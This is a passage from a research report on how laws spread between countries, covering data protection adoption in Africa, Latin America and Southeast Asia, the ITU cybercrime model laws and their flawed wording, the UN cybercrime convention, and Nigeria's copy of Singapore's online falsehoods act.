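The SADC model law on data protection, finished in 2012, is not binding. It came out of the same ITU project as the other SADC texts on Namibia's list, which also produced a model law for Central Africa. The drafts overlap with the ECOWAS act but differ on points that matter to companies. For instance, under the ECOWAS act a company needs people's consent before it can use their data for direct marketing, whereas the SADC text only gives them a right to object. East Africa's framework, which a UN trade body helped to write, doesn't cover direct marketing and lets each government decide what kind of regulator to have. King'ori argues that having several regional texts to choose from helped fragment African law, the opposite of what their sponsors intended.

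Like the SADC model law, Zimbabwe's 2021 act and Eswatini's 2022 act both include a duty to report data breaches. The model law also calls for an independent authority to enforce the rules, but both countries gave that job to their existing telecoms regulators, as Ivory Coast had done in 2013 under the ECOWAS act. This saves money, but a telecoms regulator often has close ties to the ministry and to the companies whose data use it is supposed to police.

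The African Union adopted its Convention on Cyber Security and Personal Data Protection, known as the Malabo Convention, in 2014. It needed fifteen ratifications, had only thirteen in 2022, and entered into force in June 2023. Its data protection chapter follows the EU's 1995 directive, which the EU had replaced five years before the convention took effect. The African Union's 2018 guidelines cover some newer ideas, such as building privacy into the design of a product, but they are not binding.

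Guinea's 2016 law follows the Malabo Convention in covering cybersecurity and personal data in one statute. However, ratifying the convention has not always led to legislation. Namibia had ratified it by 2022 but has not finished its data protection bill.

Cottier and Greenleaf found nothing distinctively African in any of the regional texts. The local additions are in national laws. Some protect dead people's data, and some require the regulator to publish the cases it has investigated. Many African countries still make organisations notify the regulator, or ask its permission, before they process data. Cottier and Greenleaf call this system cumbersome and out of date, and the EU dropped its own general version when it adopted the GDPR.

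### Latin America

Latin American countries had their own tradition to build on. Habeas data, a constitutional right to see the information the state holds about you, first appeared in Brazil's 1988 constitution and then spread through the region. Detailed statutes came later, and most followed European models. In *Follow the Leader*, Carrillo and Jackson (2022) found that 12 of the 20 countries they examined in South and Central America had a general data protection law at the end of 2021.

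In 2017 the Ibero-American Data Protection Network, an association of regulators founded in 2003, adopted a set of regional standards that bind no state. Spain has a prominent role in the network, whose agenda for 2015–2018 included promoting the European model, partly to help Spanish companies transfer data to Latin America. Panama (2019) and Ecuador (2021) passed data protection laws after the standards came out, and both included a right to data portability, which lets people take their data from one company to another. But the standards and the GDPR both contain that right, so it doesn't show which text the drafters used. Ecuador's law names the GDPR as an influence, and the country's legislators cut a right to be forgotten from the draft.

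Carrillo and Jackson checked new laws and bills for nine features of the GDPR, and chose features whose presence is easy to verify. Brazil's law of 2018 has nearly all of them, but in softer forms:

| Subject | GDPR | Brazil's 2018 law |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting a data breach to the regulator | Within 72 hours where feasible | Within a reasonable period that the regulator defines |
| Highest fine | 4% of worldwide turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher | 2% of revenue in Brazil, up to 50 million reais |
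| Impact assessment | Compulsory where the risk is high | When the regulator asks for one |
| Regulator | Fully independent | Originally part of the executive |

The ceiling on fines matters most for the largest companies. Fifty million reais was about $9 million at the time, a small sum for a global platform, whereas 4% of its worldwide turnover could be billions of dollars.

Other countries borrowed more selectively. Uruguay's 2018 reform added breach reporting, impact assessments and data protection officers (staff who oversee a company's compliance), but left out data portability and tougher sanctions. Panama adopted few of the GDPR's innovations apart from data portability. In 2017, Chile's government sent Congress a bill that drew heavily on the GDPR but didn't mention EU law. It presented the bill as a way to meet the standards of the OECD, which Chile had joined. Congress did not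 pass a reform until 2024. Carrillo and Jackson found that legislators across the region preferred general rules and left the details to later regulations.

### Southeast Asia and the dispute over EU pressure

Carrillo and Jackson read the textual similarities as signs of European influence, but warn that correlation does not prove causation. As evidence of motive, they note that Argentina's government proposed a new law in 2018 to keep its favourable status with the EU, and named the GDPR as the standard to emulate.

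Corning puts more weight on domestic causes in *The diffusion of data privacy laws in Southeast Asia* (2024). The study distinguishes "scripting", the drafting of clauses that resemble the GDPR, from "problematisation", in which a government comes to see data privacy as a problem that needs a law. Scripting alone shows the EU's influence, but Corning argues that problematisation reveals local demand, as societies moved online and threats to data security grew.

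Indonesia fits this account. Its data protection bill had been before parliament since 2020, and legislators passed it in September 2022, within weeks of a series of leaks by a hacker called Bjorka. The leaks can help explain when the bill passed, but not its contents, because the bill already existed.

Events in Brazil were similar. Rafael Zanatta, who directs a Brazilian privacy think tank, told Swift that the Cambridge Analytica scandal and the start of the GDPR created a brief opening to pass a data protection law in 2018, before a presidential election. Zanatta also partly credits Belgium's football team, because a Brazilian victory in that year's World Cup would have brought a national holiday and delayed the vote on the law.

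The two studies disagree less than they seem to. European texts explain much of the laws' content, and domestic politics much of their timing. It is still disputed whether these countries would have legislated at all without European pressure, and neither shared clauses nor a scandal shortly before a law passed can settle that. Corning calls the domestic process "learning", but reacting to leaks at home differs from learning from other countries' results.

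### Was EU market access the reward?

An adequacy decision is an EU finding that a country protects personal data well enough for data to flow there freely. Without one, companies usually need special contracts or other safeguards for each kind of transfer. An adequacy decision is the clearest reward the EU offers for copying its law, but very few countries in the Global South have received one.

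Argentina was the first Latin American country to receive an EU adequacy decision, in 2003, and Uruguay followed in 2012. They were still the only two in the region in 2021. Brazil passed its law in 2018, but the European Commission did not publish a draft decision for it until September 2025. Greenleaf and Cottier reported in 2020 that 32 African countries had enacted data privacy laws and that the EU had found none of them adequate. Of the more than forty laws in Africa and Latin America, including twelve in Latin America, only two had led to adequacy decisions.

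The reward therefore cannot explain most of the adoptions, though the hope of receiving it might. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026), a paper from a Washington think tank critical of EU regulation, says that the EU encouraged countries to join Convention 108 as a stepping stone to GDPR-style rules and the European market. There is some evidence for this. The GDPR's preamble tells the Commission to take membership of the convention into account, and at a 2016 conference described in Greenleaf's *Renewing data protection Convention 108* (2016), EU officials called membership a key element of their assessment.

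But by 2021, joining had not led to an adequacy decision for any country outside Europe. Eight had joined by then, according to *The European model* (Saliou, 2021), an article for France's data protection regulator. Argentina and Uruguay already had adequacy decisions when they joined, and the other six (Cape Verde, Mauritius, Mexico, Morocco, Senegal and Tunisia) had none.

A treaty obligation did not reliably produce laws either. Saliou notes that the EU's 2008 trade agreement with Caribbean states contractually required a national data protection framework. Guyana and Suriname both signed it, but Carrillo and Jackson found that neither had a data protection law in 2021.

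The prospect of EU adequacy status explains revisions to data protection laws better than it explains first laws. Argentina and Uruguay already had that status and could have lost it when the GDPR replaced the directive, and both began updating their laws. Brazil gave its regulator more autonomy in 2022, and the Commission considers a regulator's independence when it assesses adequacy. The draft adequacy decision for Brazil came three years later. This sequence is consistent with Brazil making the change to gain adequacy, but doesn't prove it, because Brazilian campaigners had wanted an independent regulator anyway.

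Pressure can also come from countries outside Europe. The ECOWAS, SADC and Central African texts all restrict transfers to countries without adequate protection, and Greenleaf found in 2016 that most laws outside Europe limited data exports in some way. In principle, a country without a data protection law therefore risks losing data from its neighbours too, but it is hard to find out how often their regulators actually block a transfer.

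### Which features survived copying

Countries that borrowed data protection laws most often kept the oldest and simplest rights. The 2018 figures below come from Greenleaf's survey of just over 30 countries outside Europe, and the African figures come from Cottier and Greenleaf.

| Feature | Laws that contain it |
|---|---|
| Right to correct one's data | 35 of 35 African laws (2022) |
| Right to see one's data | 34 of 35 African laws (2022) |
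| Right to object to processing | 17 countries (2018) |
| Duty to report serious breaches to the regulator | 15 countries (2018) |
| Compulsory data protection officers for some processing | 10 countries (2018) |
| Compulsory impact assessments for high-risk processing | 4 countries (2018) |
| Duty to demonstrate compliance | 3 countries (2018) |

Lawful grounds for processing and limits on data transfers also survived as the laws spread. Cottier and Greenleaf put both in the second generation of principles, and found African laws clearly consistent with the principles of that generation. Countries vary the list of grounds, though, as the Caribbean and southern African clauses show.

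The newer features at the bottom of the table had had little time to spread by 2018, which partly explains their low numbers. They are also expensive. A right of correction takes one sentence to write into law and costs little until somebody uses it, but impact assessments need trained people in companies to write them and at the regulator to read them. Clarisse Girot, a specialist in Asian privacy law, told Saliou that the GDPR was "disproportionate" for countries trying to adopt decades of European law within a few years, because neither companies nor regulators had the means to apply it.

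Countries that copied European data protection laws weakened the limits on the state more than those on businesses. Tunisia modelled its law on France's but exempted public bodies from obligations when processing data. Malaysia's 2010 act does not apply to the federal or state governments, and India's 2023 act lets the government exempt its agencies on grounds such as security and public order. A citizen of one of these countries may therefore have a European-style right over data held by a shop but not over data held by the police.

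Constitutions and courts sometimes filled the gaps that governments left. In May 2020, Brazil's Supreme Court struck down a measure that made telecoms companies hand over the data of more than 140 million people to the national statistics institute. Brazil's borrowed data protection law had not yet taken effect, and the court relied on rights in the country's constitution. In 2021, Mexico's Supreme Court suspended data collection for a central register of mobile phone users.

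The regulator's independence is less secure in practice than on paper. African laws widely adopted it as one of the second-generation principles, yet several countries, including Zimbabwe, gave the role to telecoms regulators. Independence can also be lost later. In 2025 Mexico abolished its autonomous regulator and moved the work to a government ministry, even though the country is a party to Convention 108 and to the protocol that requires an independent authority.

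### Late, absent and underfunded regulators

In November 2018, Greenleaf listed nine countries whose laws provided for a data protection regulator but that had not yet appointed one: Algeria, Angola, Brazil, Guinea, Mauritania, Nicaragua, Niger, Saint Kitts and Nevis, and the Seychelles. Six of them had passed their laws within about the previous two years, so they had had little time to make an appointment. The laws in Angola, Nicaragua and the Seychelles were older, with Nicaragua's dating from 2012.

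The same slides also show that a score based on legal texts can miss whether a law is carried out in practice. The GDPR feature that had spread furthest was a regulator with the power to make binding decisions and impose sanctions, which Greenleaf credited to about 20 countries outside Europe. These included Angola, Brazil, Guinea and Mauritania. All four had laws providing for such a regulator, but none had one in practice.

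Long delays between passing a law and setting up a regulator have continued. The association of French-speaking regulators helped Madagascar's justice ministry revise its draft data protection law, which parliament passed in 2014, but the country did not set up its regulator until August 2022. IAPP's *Notes on the updated Global Privacy Law and DPA Directory* lists Ecuador and Indonesia among the countries that have only recently introduced an enforcement agency, although their laws date from 2021 and 2022.

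Some regulators have been active. Colombia's has enforced the law against companies including WhatsApp. Brazil's issued rules on sanctions in July 2021, a month before it could impose them. Morocco's has an agreement to share expertise with Rwanda's new regulator. This is South–South borrowing of practice, and it is probably more useful to Rwanda than another clause in its law would be.

There is much less evidence on the laws' funding and results than on their texts. Girot's remark is an informed judgement, given without budget or staff figures. About 90% of the countries with laws in 2018 had provided for a separate regulator, but that figure doesn't show how many complaints regulators resolve or whether companies pay their fines. The record supports only the claim that governments often created enforcement bodies years after they created the duties. It doesn't show what share of borrowed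 privacy laws is unenforced.

### What to look for in AI laws

If AI laws spread in the same way, similar bills should cluster by language and legal tradition as much as by regional bloc. Researchers can test this by looking for an equivalent of Senegal's clause on linking files, meaning a provision that appears in several countries' bills but not in the EU's AI Act.

AI law also offers a clearer test of whether governments copied the GDPR mainly in the hope of an adequacy decision. The AI Act has no equivalent of that decision, so a country that copies it does not gain general access to the European market. If the hope of adequacy was the main reason, governments are likely to copy the AI Act less closely than the GDPR, or to drop its more expensive duties sooner. If they copy it just as closely, prestige, convenience or domestic demand probably mattered more in data protection too.

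The spread of data protection laws suggests that broad principles and individual rights, such as a right to an explanation of an automated decision, will be copied into AI laws largely intact. Duties that need specialist staff, such as testing a system before release, are more likely to become optional or be left to later regulations. Each country will probably cap fines at a level that large foreign developers can afford. Exemptions for the police, the army and the intelligence services are likely to be wider than in the law being copied.

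The most useful check on each AI law is to look at dates and budgets, including when its main duties begin, when the government appoints the regulator, and how many technical staff that regulator has a year later. A country that gives the work to an unfunded office inside a ministry would be repeating what happened with privacy laws, however closely its statute follows the European one.

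## What did the cybercrime model laws pass on to the countries that used them?

The origins of cybercrime laws are easier to trace than those of data protection laws. Many of the texts that African, Caribbean and Pacific governments have worked from derive from the Budapest Convention, a cybercrime treaty that the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2001. Its members must criminalize conduct such as breaking into computer systems, give the police powers to search computers and obtain data, and help investigators from other member states. Countries outside Europe can join, and the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026) listed 82 parties in June 2026.

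The convention tells states what their laws must achieve but leaves the wording to them, which is hard for a ministry without a specialist in electronic evidence. Article 19, for example, requires a power to search computers, and Article 15 requires safeguards for every such power, including independent supervision and limits on scope and duration. Jamil (2014) warns in *Cybercrime Model Laws* that a drafter who reads Article 19 alone may write the power and leave out the safeguards. A good model law would supply wording for both the power and its safeguards.

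### From Budapest to three regions

The Commonwealth wrote the first of these model laws. An expert group set up for its law ministers finished the text in 2002, basing it on the convention. Tonga drew on it for a 2003 act, and Antigua and Barbuda did the same for a 2006 act. Jamil, a barrister from Pakistan, rates it the best of the model laws but lists several gaps. For example, it has no offences of computer fraud or forgery, and it leaves international cooperation to a separate Commonwealth document. By 2014 Jamil could no longer find the model law on the Commonwealth's website.

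The ITU then produced versions for three regions, under the EU-funded programme that also produced SADC's data protection model law. The texts are known by their projects' names.

| Text | Region | Main source | Who drafted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIPCAR (2010) | Caribbean | Commonwealth model law | ITU consultants, with comments from workshops |
| HIPSSA, or the SADC model law (2012) | Southern Africa | HIPCAR | ITU consultants, with comments from workshops |
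| ICB4PAC (early 2010s) | Pacific | HIPCAR | A small group in Fiji led by an ITU consultant |

Jamil found that the Pacific text also contains several provisions from a cybercrime law that Pakistan had already repealed, and traced them to a former drafter from Pakistan's technology ministry. The ITU text therefore includes South–South borrowing that a Pacific official could not have recognized just by reading it.

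A few consultants carried the texts from region to region. *Cybercrime and the SADC Model Law* (Gercke, 2013) is a set of slides from an ITU workshop in Windhoek on moving the model into Namibian law. In its *Papua New Guinea Cybercrime Policy 2014* (2014), the Government of Papua New Guinea thanked Gercke for advice and said it had based its policy on the ITU's Pacific model. At a workshop in Harare, an ITU expert presented a ready draft of a Zimbabwean bill (Tembo, 2013, *Overview of Draft Zimbabwe Computer Crime and Cybercrime Bill*). Both African workshops were about "national transposition", the EU's term for putting a binding directive into national law, although no SADC state had a duty to adopt the model.

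### Did governments approve the texts?

Jamil doubts that states negotiated the contents of the model laws. According to Jamil, most of the people at the workshops had no mandate from their governments, and the ITU's member states never formally agreed to the texts. Drafters in small ministries assume that states negotiated them because the covers carry the emblems of the ITU, the EU and regional bodies. Jamil also searched SADC's own website and found no mention of the SADC model law. Of all the model laws in the study, only the Commonwealth's had gone through anything like an official process between governments.

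However, Caribbean states had asked for common rules, and the CARICOM secretariat helped set up the project. MISA Zimbabwe's *Cybersecurity and Cybercrime Laws in the SADC Region*, a review by a press freedom group, reports that SADC did adopt the southern African text, which MISA dates to 2013, so Jamil may be wrong about approval in southern Africa. Even so, a regional body can adopt a consultant's text without its members debating any of the clauses, and bad clauses are usually removed during such debate.

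Jamil was not a neutral judge, having written the paper for the committee of states that oversees the Budapest Convention. The Council of Europe promotes that convention to the same governments that the ITU was advising, and Jamil recommends a well-funded campaign to support it. Jamil also judges the model laws largely by how closely they follow the convention, so a new offence counts as a defect even if a country had a use for it. The paper's quotations from the model laws are more useful than its verdicts, because readers can assess them without accepting that benchmark.

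### New offences with European origins

HIPCAR introduced an offence of "illegal remaining", which covers staying logged in to a computer system without permission, even if the person does nothing else. It also introduced "data espionage", which covers obtaining protected data "not meant for" the person who takes it. Jamil treats both as clumsy inventions that add nothing to the convention's offences.

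The ITU's drafters took these offences from continental European law. France has punished people who fraudulently enter or remain in a computer system since 1988. The data espionage clause is almost a literal translation of section 202a of Germany's criminal code, including the odd phrase about data not meant for the offender. HIPCAR's categories of internet company, which Jamil describes as previously unknown in legislation, also came from European law. Its definition of a caching provider, a company that stores copies of data briefly to speed up delivery, follows the EU's E-Commerce Directive of 2000 almost word for word. These borrowings explain why a Commonwealth statute read so strangely to a common-law barrister. They also mean that European law reached the Caribbean by more than one route.

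Under HIPCAR, an internet company avoids liability for content if it quickly removes the material after an order from "any public authority or court". The EU directive also allowed administrative authorities to order removals, but companies in Europe can challenge such orders in court. HIPCAR has no equivalent procedure, and Jamil points out that an order could cover lawful material and companies based abroad. A ministry could therefore have a news article taken down without a judge's approval.

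Other additions made ordinary behaviour criminal. HIPCAR's spam offence can apply to one unwanted email sent to one person, while American law lets companies send commercial email until the recipient opts out. Under the Pacific text, repeated "insult or annoyance" can count as cyberstalking even without a threat.

A clause in the Pacific text states that a country may criminalise racial and religious acts committed by electronic means. It defines no offence and gives states no power they lacked, so Jamil's further claim that the text creates offences of blasphemy and defamation of religion is overstated. The danger is that the clause endorses such laws. Jamil reports that the ITU consultant who drafted the text recommended it to Pakistan's government because, unlike the Budapest Convention, it specifically allowed states to criminalise blasphemy online.

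### What the drafters left out

The ITU model laws kept the convention's police powers but left out most of the safeguards on them. Jamil scored each model law against the convention and other standards, giving zero for a missing element and a negative score, down to minus 10, for a harmful one. For the offence of illegal access, the Commonwealth model law scored 5 and all three ITU model laws scored 4. For conditions and safeguards on police powers, the Commonwealth model law scored 4 and the ITU model laws scored minus 7.

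The smaller differences between scores are not reliable. Jamil says that the Caribbean and southern African texts differ in only four respects, none of which concerns the grounds for using police powers. Yet on those grounds the Caribbean text scored 0 and the southern African one minus 10. The direction of the large gap is believable because other reviewers found the same weakness. MISA criticises section 32 of the SADC model law for treating keystroke loggers as forensic tools, and wants closer supervision by judges. Keystroke loggers are programs or devices that record everything a person types, including passwords.

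The Caribbean and southern African texts also have no rules on international cooperation, and the Pacific text has a single general provision. This omission is serious because the suspect or the evidence is often in another country. The added offences make the problem worse, since states commonly help each other only with conduct that both treat as a crime. A country that asks for help over an insulting message may therefore get none. Jamil feared that its officials would then blame members of the Budapest Convention for refusing to cooperate on what looked like an international standard.

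### Following a faulty phrase

HIPCAR punishes a person who acts without a lawful excuse or justification "or in excess of a lawful excuse or justification". Jamil observes that a person can exceed their authority but not an excuse. The quoted phrase is not in the Commonwealth text, so it is a mark of the ITU's editing. It is a particularly good marker because it does little harm: judges can guess what it means, so drafters have no urgent reason to correct it.

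MISA quotes the full phrase from Lesotho's draft bill. The draft's list of crimes begins with illegal access, illegal remaining and illegal interception, the same order in which slides from ITU (2013) present the SADC model's offences. A Zimbabwean draft also contains the phrase, and it still has the model's blanks where the maximum fine and prison term should be.

These are drafts, and a parliament can correct a bill before passing it. Botswana's enacted law defines the offence of interfering with a computer using only the older Commonwealth wording, "without lawful excuse or justification". Its drafters either worked from the Commonwealth text or noticed the ITU's mistake. The ITU's mistaken wording in the Lesotho and Zimbabwe drafts is good evidence that the model reached ministries there, but not that the mistake became law.

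The contents page of Zambia's *The Cyber Security and the Cyber Crimes DRAFT Bill 2017* (2018) lists "illegal remaining", "spamming" and an offence concerning racist and xenophobic material. HIPSSA had added the last of these to the Caribbean text, so its southern African version is the more likely source. The bill's definition of such material could settle the matter. HIPSSA accidentally left out the comma between "video" and "audio" in its definition, and any national law with the same mistake would almost certainly derive from HIPSSA's text.

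Jamil found several provisions nearly identical to HIPSSA's in a Tanzanian bill of 2013 and a Kenyan bill of 2014. Kenya does not belong to SADC, so the wording had spread beyond the bloc the model law is named after. Tanzania did not pass its cybercrime act until 2015, and Kenya until 2018, so Jamil's 2014 comparison cannot show how much of the wording the final acts kept.

The route from model law to national law is easier to document where governments or the ITU recorded it. ITU's *Cybercrime* describes a July 2012 workshop in Trinidad and Tobago to review and adopt a framework based on HIPCAR. In Papua New Guinea, the policy that credits the Pacific model came out in 2014, and parliament later passed the *Cybercrime Code Act 2016*. The act has separate divisions for content offences and investigative powers, and a part on internet service providers. This structure is consistent with the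 ITU's approach but doesn't prove copying.

Governments can still change course after borrowing a consultancy text. The World Bank paid for a fourth such text, a model bill for the eastern Caribbean. It contained only one offence that Jamil recognised as cybercrime, illegal access, and also criminalised prank calls to the police. Grenada and Dominica both based bills on it. Grenada promised to remove some clauses, and Dominica began to review its bill after the Council of Europe and other organisations offered help. Dominica's review also came with outside advice, which suggests that specialists were still in short supply.

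### Laws older than their supposed source

Some of Jamil's other attributions conflict with the dates. Jamil says that Mauritius and Uganda adapted provisions from HIPSSA, but dates the Mauritian act to 2002 and the Ugandan one to 2011. The SADC model law appeared in 2012, so Mauritius cannot have used it, and Uganda could have done so only if an early draft was circulating. Both countries call their statute a computer misuse act, as Britain did in 1990, so they more likely drew on a common British or Commonwealth source.

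Barbados may be a third case. Jamil calls its legislation "more or less identical" to HIPCAR without giving a date. Digital Watch's *Model legislative text on cybercrime, e-crime and electronic evidence* (2010) dates the HIPCAR text to January 2010. If Jamil meant the Barbadian Computer Misuse Act of 2005, the resemblance must come from an older source, probably the Commonwealth model.

It is unclear whether Saint Kitts and Nevis borrowed from the HIPCAR model law or the model law borrowed from Saint Kitts and Nevis. Jamil says the country's 2009 act was the first to adopt HIPCAR's language, taking it from a draft. But ITU records that the project's steering committee first met in 2009 to set priorities, so the act and the model law were being developed at about the same time, and the model's drafters could have borrowed from the act. The act's drafter later became a consultant to Jamaica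 to bring Jamaican law into line with HIPCAR.

Jamil also predicted that laws based on the ITU texts would make it harder for countries to join the Budapest Convention, because officials would not give up powers they had got used to. Fiji and Kiribati, both in the Pacific project's region, joined in 2024, as did Grenada. Papua New Guinea joined in May 2026, ten years after passing its cybercrime act. The laws were a smaller obstacle than Jamil expected, although joining doesn't prove that a country has repaired its safeguards.

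### Arrests under cybercrime laws

Governments have used cybercrime laws against people who had not hacked anything. *Cybercrime Laws* (Brouillette, Wiseman and Simiyu, 2025), a report for the International Press Institute, reviewed the laws of 30 countries in Africa, Asia, the Middle East and Latin America. It found that many go well beyond crimes that require a computer and punish vaguely defined kinds of speech, such as content that upsets "public order". In Nigeria, the authorities have repeatedly used a 2015 cyberstalking offence against journalists and activists. In Uganda, police arrested nine people from an online broadcaster, and prosecutors charged two of them with cyberstalking the president.

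The institute chose countries where it had already seen growing use of these laws against journalists, so its 30 cases can't be used to estimate how common such abuse is worldwide, but they do show that it isn't confined to one region or legal tradition.

More recent cases come from CIPESA (2026), a brief by an African digital rights organisation. In November 2025, Niger arrested six journalists after they shared an invitation to a press conference on social media. It charged them under a cybercrime law that it had amended in 2024 to bring back prison sentences. In June 2026, Mali arrested two journalists under its cybercrime law for criticising the military government's record on press freedom. One of them had earlier spoken in public about the misuse of that law.

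MISA Zimbabwe reports criticism that southern African laws passed after 2013 copied the SADC model's vague definitions through a "cut and paste approach". The criticism is fair where the wording matches. But Nigeria, Niger and Mali are outside SADC, and the false-news offences that appear in many recent prosecutions are not among the additions Jamil found in the ITU texts. National politicians wrote many of the harshest speech offences themselves. The models probably influenced national laws in a more general way, by setting a precedent for punishing annoying messages under a cybercrime act and by supplying police powers with few limits.

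### Courts, reforms and Zambia's new laws

Courts have removed some of these offences. In 2026 Uganda's Constitutional Court struck down parts of a 2022 amendment to the Computer Misuse Act as too vague, including offences of sending messages that ridicule or demean someone. The same year, Kenya's Court of Appeal struck down the false-publication offences in the 2018 act. It reasoned that a ban on falsehood would catch people who innocently share false information, and that the truth is often in dispute. CIPESA contrasts these rulings with Tanzania, where legal challenges have had little success and the 2015 act remains largely intact.

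In 2020 a regional court ruled that Nigeria's cybercrime act had provisions that could restrict free expression and privacy. Parliament narrowed the act's cyberstalking offence in 2024 by requiring proof of intent to cause harm, but the arrests continued. CIPESA mentions two people in Kano detained over Facebook posts that criticised public building projects. Police can still hold a critic for days under an offence that a prosecutor could never prove, so a narrower definition helps only if somebody stops weak cases early.

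In April 2025, Zambia replaced its combined cybersecurity and cybercrime act with two new acts. The old act was passed in 2021, just before an election won by Hakainde Hichilema, who had promised to repeal repressive laws. Masara (2025), in *How Zambia's Cyber Laws Rebrand Repression*, argues that the new acts go further. They require communications companies to install equipment for full-time monitoring and to keep "critical" information inside the country. They also set prison terms for electronic statements that expose someone to "ridicule, contempt, hatred or embarrassment", although Hichilema had earlier abolished the crime of defaming the president.

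The monitoring duty is less new than Masara suggests, since CIPESA notes that the 2021 act already required companies to support real-time monitoring. The defamation clause seems to owe little to the ITU. "Hatred, ridicule or contempt" is the old English wording for libel, which Zambia inherited with the common law. Ugandan judges rejected an offence based on ridicule less than a year later, but their decision has no force in Zambia. Consultants can copy a clause from one country's law into another's draft, but a court ruling against that clause helps people abroad only if lawyers there raise it and their own judges agree.

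### A UN convention that Russia started

Criminal law also spreads through diplomacy. Russia helped prepare the Budapest Convention but was the only Council of Europe member at the time that never signed it. Its officials objected that one article infringed national sovereignty, which a former head of the convention committee's secretariat calls a misreading. According to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against 'extremism'*, Russia presented a rival draft in 2016 at a St Petersburg forum sponsored by its security service, the FSB. It brought a public draft to the UN in 2017, and in 2019 it won a General Assembly resolution to start work on a treaty. The Assembly adopted the UN Convention against Cybercrime on 24 December 2024.

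Russia got its UN cybercrime treaty, but other countries largely determined the contents. Russia had wanted offences of extremism, subversion and discrediting the authorities, but the final text mostly covers hacking, fraud and similar crimes. Chatham House's *The AU can help African countries adopt the UN cybercrime convention* (2025) reports that Western countries made most of the defining submissions and that the Budapest Convention was a main source of guidance. Algeria chaired the drafting committee. Egypt asked for an offence of blackmail, and Nigeria asked for offences from its own statute, including the cyberstalking offence it had used against journalists. The convention's focus on crimes that depend on computers left little room for such proposals. A country that starts a negotiation can lose control of the text, particularly when its opponents can draw on a treaty that dozens of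 states already use, such as the Budapest Convention.

African governments had their own reasons to support the UN treaty. Many wanted firmer promises of training and technical help, and some said the African Union's Malabo Convention was inadequate. Chatham House now wants the African Union to write model legislation to accompany the treaty. The UN Economic Commission for Africa had already published *Guidelines for a model law on computer-enabled and computer-related crimes* in 2023, so the region may soon have a new set of model texts.

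Critics fear that authoritarian governments will use the UN convention to pursue opponents abroad, because it requires members to be able to intercept internet traffic and to share electronic evidence with foreign investigators. Its defenders can reply that the Budapest Convention has similar powers, that the UN text commits states to respect human rights, and that states may refuse requests that amount to political persecution. Meduza adds that members must be able to act on individual requests but need not store everyone's traffic. These limits are real, but the right to refuse protects a dissident only if the government receiving the request wants to refuse it, so two governments that both jail journalists can easily cooperate.

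### Many signatures and three ratifications

Seventy-two countries signed the UN cybercrime convention at or around the ceremony in Hanoi in October 2025. Tennant, of the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, described that number as unexpectedly high. *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026) reports that 96 had signed by 4 December 2026, including two-thirds of the EU's members but not the United States. India, Indonesia and Botswana signed in September 2026. UNODC, the UN's crime office, says signing closes on 31 December.

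Only Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam have ratified the UN cybercrime convention, which needs 40 ratifications to take effect. The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* lists their reservations, and all three refuse to let other members take disputes over the treaty to the International Court of Justice. Qatar also rejects Articles 14 to 16, on child sexual abuse material, the grooming of children and the sharing of intimate images without consent, because it says they conflict with Islamic law and its social values. Vietnam, which hosted the signing, declared that the convention has no direct effect in its courts. Russia plans to ratify with its own reservations.

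Some governments already want to extend the UN Cybercrime Convention. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) describes proposals from China and Russia that would bring back much of what the negotiations left out. China's proposal would criminalize intentionally spreading false information with AI, and could make advertising, technical and payment firms liable if they should have known that criminals were using their services. Russia's covers extremism, certain statements about history and the criminal use of AI, and has a catch-all clause for other intentional acts that cause substantial harm.

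The EU wants evidence of a gap before anyone writes a new offence, and the United Kingdom would ask whether both the convention and other treaties fall short. Norway opposes new offences where technology doesn't materially change the crime, and New Zealand argues that a new technology doesn't by itself justify new obligations. This is a strong reply on AI because the convention doesn't depend on particular technologies, so fraud committed with an AI system can already fall under it. China's proposal would mainly add a speech offence.

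States have not agreed on how to run the convention's meetings. Talks in January 2026 failed over the rules for letting campaign groups and other outsiders take part, including whether they may refer to the situation in a particular country. States will meet again in January 2027 to consider whether to negotiate a protocol. The Chinese and Russian proposals could matter even if states reject them, because a ministry drafting an AI offence can already copy the wording.

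## How did rules for online platforms move from one country to another?

Model laws have played a smaller part in the spread of rules for social media and other online platforms. A government that wanted a law on false news or removal deadlines usually took the text from one foreign statute. This makes copying easier to check, because a researcher can compare the new law with a single likely source.

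### Nigeria's bill and Singapore's act

In May 2019 Singapore's parliament passed the *Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act 2019*, which lets ministers order people and platforms to correct or remove false statements. That November, Senator Mohammed Sani Musa introduced the *Protection from Internet Falsehoods and Manipulation and Other Related Matters Bill 2019* in Nigeria. The bill follows the act's contents and the sequence in which they appear.

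| Subject | Singapore's act | Nigeria's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Main offence | Section 7: communicating a false statement likely to harm security, public health, elections or trust in government | Clause 3: transmitting one, with nearly the same list of harms |
| Order to publish a correction | Section 11: "Correction Direction" | Clause 7: "Correction Regulation" |
| Order to stop | Section 12: "Stop Communication Direction" | Clause 8: "Stop Transmission Regulation" |
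| Grounds for winning an appeal | Section 17: the person did not communicate it, it is true or not a statement of fact, or compliance is technically impossible | Clause 13: the same |
| Highest penalty for an individual for the main offence, without bots or fake accounts | S$50,000 and five years in prison | 300,000 naira (under $1,000 at the time) and three years in prison |

Singapore's list of harms includes anything "prejudicial to the security of Singapore or any part of Singapore". The Nigerian version changes only the country's name, so the Jaccard distance between the two phrases is 0.2.

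The mistakes in the Nigerian bill are even better evidence that it was copied from Singapore's act. Somebody replaced "communication" with "transmission" throughout the text, which turned Singapore's "telecommunication service" into a "teletransmission service". Clause 11 refers to applying "under Clause 19" to change an order. Section 19 of Singapore's act covers such applications, but clause 19 of the bill is about something else. The bill also sets a penalty for disobeying a "Remedial Order", although none of its clauses creates one. In Singapore, these orders come from section 24, which is about making correction notices easy to see. The Nigerian drafters left that section out.

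Replacing words also made the Nigerian bill harder to understand. The drafters often changed "statement" to "declaration", but Singapore's act already used "Declaration" for an official notice against a website that repeatedly carries falsehoods. As a result, "declaration" means both the falsehood and the notice in parts of the bill.

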